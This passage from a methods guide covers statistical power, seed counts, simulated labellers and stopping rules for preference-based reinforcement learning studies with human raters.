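Confirming the gain would mean labelling 2,400 pairs once, which takes 20 hours of rater time, six times the 3 hours 20 minutes needed for the 400 training labels. A small study should accept or reject the forecast without trying to prove so small an improvement.

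With 200 held-out pairs, the smallest gain the pilot would detect 80% of the time is 6.3 points. The two models would disagree on about 20 pairs, and the new one would have to be right on at least 15 of them for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The pilot can therefore identify a badly designed network, but it can't rank several good ones. A researcher who tries ten versions and keeps the one with the highest held-out accuracy will also overstate its accuracy, because its score was probably partly luck.

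*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates such calculations. It can simulate tests in which both models tend to fail on the same items, and it corrects the significance level for multiple comparisons. It doesn't identify which clips come from the same episode, so the researcher still has to account for that grouping.

### How many policies to train

The spread between training runs determines how many policies a comparison of returns needs. For PEBBLE on Walker with 500 labels, Metcalf and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.18 in normalised return across ten runs. With standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true difference $\Delta$ between two conditions, the number of seeds for each condition is about

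$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 13 seeds per condition, and detecting 0.1 takes 51. The spread varies a good deal between tasks and methods, and the number of seeds grows with its square:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds to detect 0.2 | Seeds to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (PEBBLE, Walker, 50 labels) | 4 | 16 |
| 0.18 (PEBBLE, Walker, 500 labels) | 13 | 51 |
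| 0.28 (contrastive REED, Cheetah, 50 labels) | 31 | 124 |

The same arithmetic is a problem for language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on lessons from training them with reinforcement learning, reports that detecting a two-point gain would take about 99 seeds per condition given the measured spread, and that almost nobody runs that many.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the standard deviation is an estimate. If returns follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.18 measured over ten runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.12 to 0.33. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would then take from 6 to 42 seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how a pilot with five runs can underestimate the standard deviation and lead researchers to use 7 seeds when they need 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds in the main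 study than the formula gives.

Very small comparisons also produce false positives. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs on Half-Cheetah and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups used the same algorithm and settings. A similar experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) gave a p-value of 0.0016.

Whether 13 seeds are practical depends on how the study collects its labels. If every run gets its own 400 human labels, two conditions with 13 seeds each need 10,400 labels, or about 87 hours of labelling. If the labels come from recorded episodes, all the runs in a condition can share them and extra seeds take only computing time, but the result then holds only for that set of labels.

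A pilot with only a few runs can reveal complete failures but not modest differences. Three successes in three runs are encouraging, but a method that succeeds only 37% of the time would produce that result in about one of every 20 such pilots.

When a study can't train more policies, it should at least show how uncertain its result is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled smaller sets of those runs. Most published work on that benchmark used three or five runs, but a study needed about 50 to 100 to estimate the median score across games precisely. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages, and using the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision.

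Agarwal and colleagues calculate the intervals by bootstrapping: they resample the runs with replacement and record how much the average changes. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrapping with fewer than 20 runs, because in their test with five runs per group it gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%. The two recommendations fit different studies. Agarwal and colleagues combine runs from many games, so even five runs per game give them 130 scores to resample, though they too found the intervals too narrow with three runs per game. A small study of one robot has only a handful of runs, so it should use Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads and requires stronger evidence from small samples. It should also list the score of every run.

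The researcher should also decide in advance when to measure the return. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. The difference between these measures was larger than the difference between the algorithms.

### Rehearsing with a simulated labeller

Before paying any raters, researchers can rehearse the whole study with a simulated labeller. This requires a reward function, but it doesn't have to capture the study's real goal. For example, researchers studying graceful walking could use forward speed as the reward in the rehearsal, with the same robot, clips, networks and software.

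The researcher starts with error-free labels. If the reward model can't reach high held-out accuracy, or the policy fails, the cause is in the software, the inputs or the training settings, and human labels would not fix it.

The next step is to add errors at the rate expected from people. Before the pilot, this rate can come from 50 pairs that two members of the team label, which takes each of them 25 minutes. After the pilot, the observed agreement rate replaces it. If both raters make independent errors at the same rate $e$ on every pair, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

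$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.75$$

This gives $e \approx 0.15$. Using the noise multiplier derived earlier, 400 labels with this error rate are about as informative as 200 correct ones.

Real raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The simulated labeller in Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref* can imitate this through a setting called $\beta$, which multiplies the difference in reward before the labeller draws its answer. When $\beta$ is zero the answers are random, and when it is very high the labeller never errs. The researcher can have the labeller judge the same pairs twice and adjust $\beta$ until the two sets of answers agree 75% of the time. Lee and colleagues varied one setting at a time, but the labeller accepts combinations, so a rehearsal can also include ties and skips at realistic rates.

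The paper on disposition drift includes a null test, in which the true effect is known to be zero. A similar test can find leaks between the training and held-out sets. The researcher gives every episode a random number and has the program label the episode with the higher number in each pair as preferred. Nothing in the robot's behaviour predicts these numbers, so the reward model should match about 50% of the held-out labels, give or take seven points with 200 pairs. If it matches 65%, it was probably trained on some of those episodes.

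Because simulated labels are free, the researcher can also repeat the entire pilot 100 times. Each time, they draw 400 new training pairs and 200 new held-out pairs, fit the curve and predict the accuracy at 800 labels. They can then measure the actual accuracy by training on 800 simulated labels and testing on thousands of pairs. The typical gap between predicted and actual accuracy shows how far to trust the curve for this robot and network, which is more relevant than the curve's record on medical sentences.

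The rehearsal can't test the instructions, however, because the program always judges by the formula it was given.

### When to change the instructions, add raters or labels, or stop

The researcher should consider the instructions first, because changing them makes some of the existing labels obsolete. In the example, accuracy can reach at most 89%, even on the most favourable reading of the agreement rate, so a study that needs 90% will not get there by collecting more labels of the same kind.

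To find out why the raters disagree, the researcher can have each of them label 50 of the pairs again on a later day, which takes 25 minutes. If they repeat 92% of their own answers but agree with each other on only 75%, they probably have different goals in mind. The researcher should then go through some of the disputed pairs with them, rewrite the instructions and have a sample relabelled. The same applies if the raters agree with each other but consistently prefer behaviour the researcher considers wrong.

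If labellers repeat only about 75% of their own answers when shown the same pairs again, the instructions are less likely to be the problem. The clips may be too similar or too short to judge, so the researcher should try longer clips or a wider range of behaviour before rewriting the instructions.

A test of new instructions should use fresh pairs, since the raters will remember the ones they discussed. Confirming that agreement has risen from 75% to 85% takes about 250 doubly labelled pairs under each version of the instructions. Confirming a rise from 75% to 90% takes about 100 per version.

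More raters are worth adding when the policy has to suit a group and the first two raters have stable but different preferences. They can also help locate the ceiling within its range, but a third label on each pair isn't enough, because with two possible answers the agreement rate already determines how often three raters will be unanimous, whatever the pattern of disagreement. A fourth label helps because that pattern affects how often four raters split evenly. At an agreement rate of 75%, they split two against two on about 9% of pairs if every pair is equally contentious, which puts the ceiling at 85%. They do so on 19% of pairs if half the pairs are coin tosses and the rest unanimous, which puts it at 75%. Two more labels on each of the 200 held-out pairs would take 3 hours 20 minutes.

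For training, a label on a new pair is usually more useful than a second label on an old one, because it both averages out mistakes and covers new behaviour.

It makes sense to collect more training labels when the reward model does much better on its training pairs than on held-out pairs, the curve is still rising over its last two sizes, and the forecast gain justifies the time. In the example, the next 400 labels should add 1.8 points in 3 hours 20 minutes. The 800 after that should add 1.2 points in 6 hours 40 minutes, about a third as much per hour.

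The researcher should write down a stopping rule before seeing any results, such as stopping when doubling the labels again is expected to add less than two points. Under that rule, the pilot in the example would stop at 400 training labels. Raters would spend any remaining time on clips of the newly trained policy, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.
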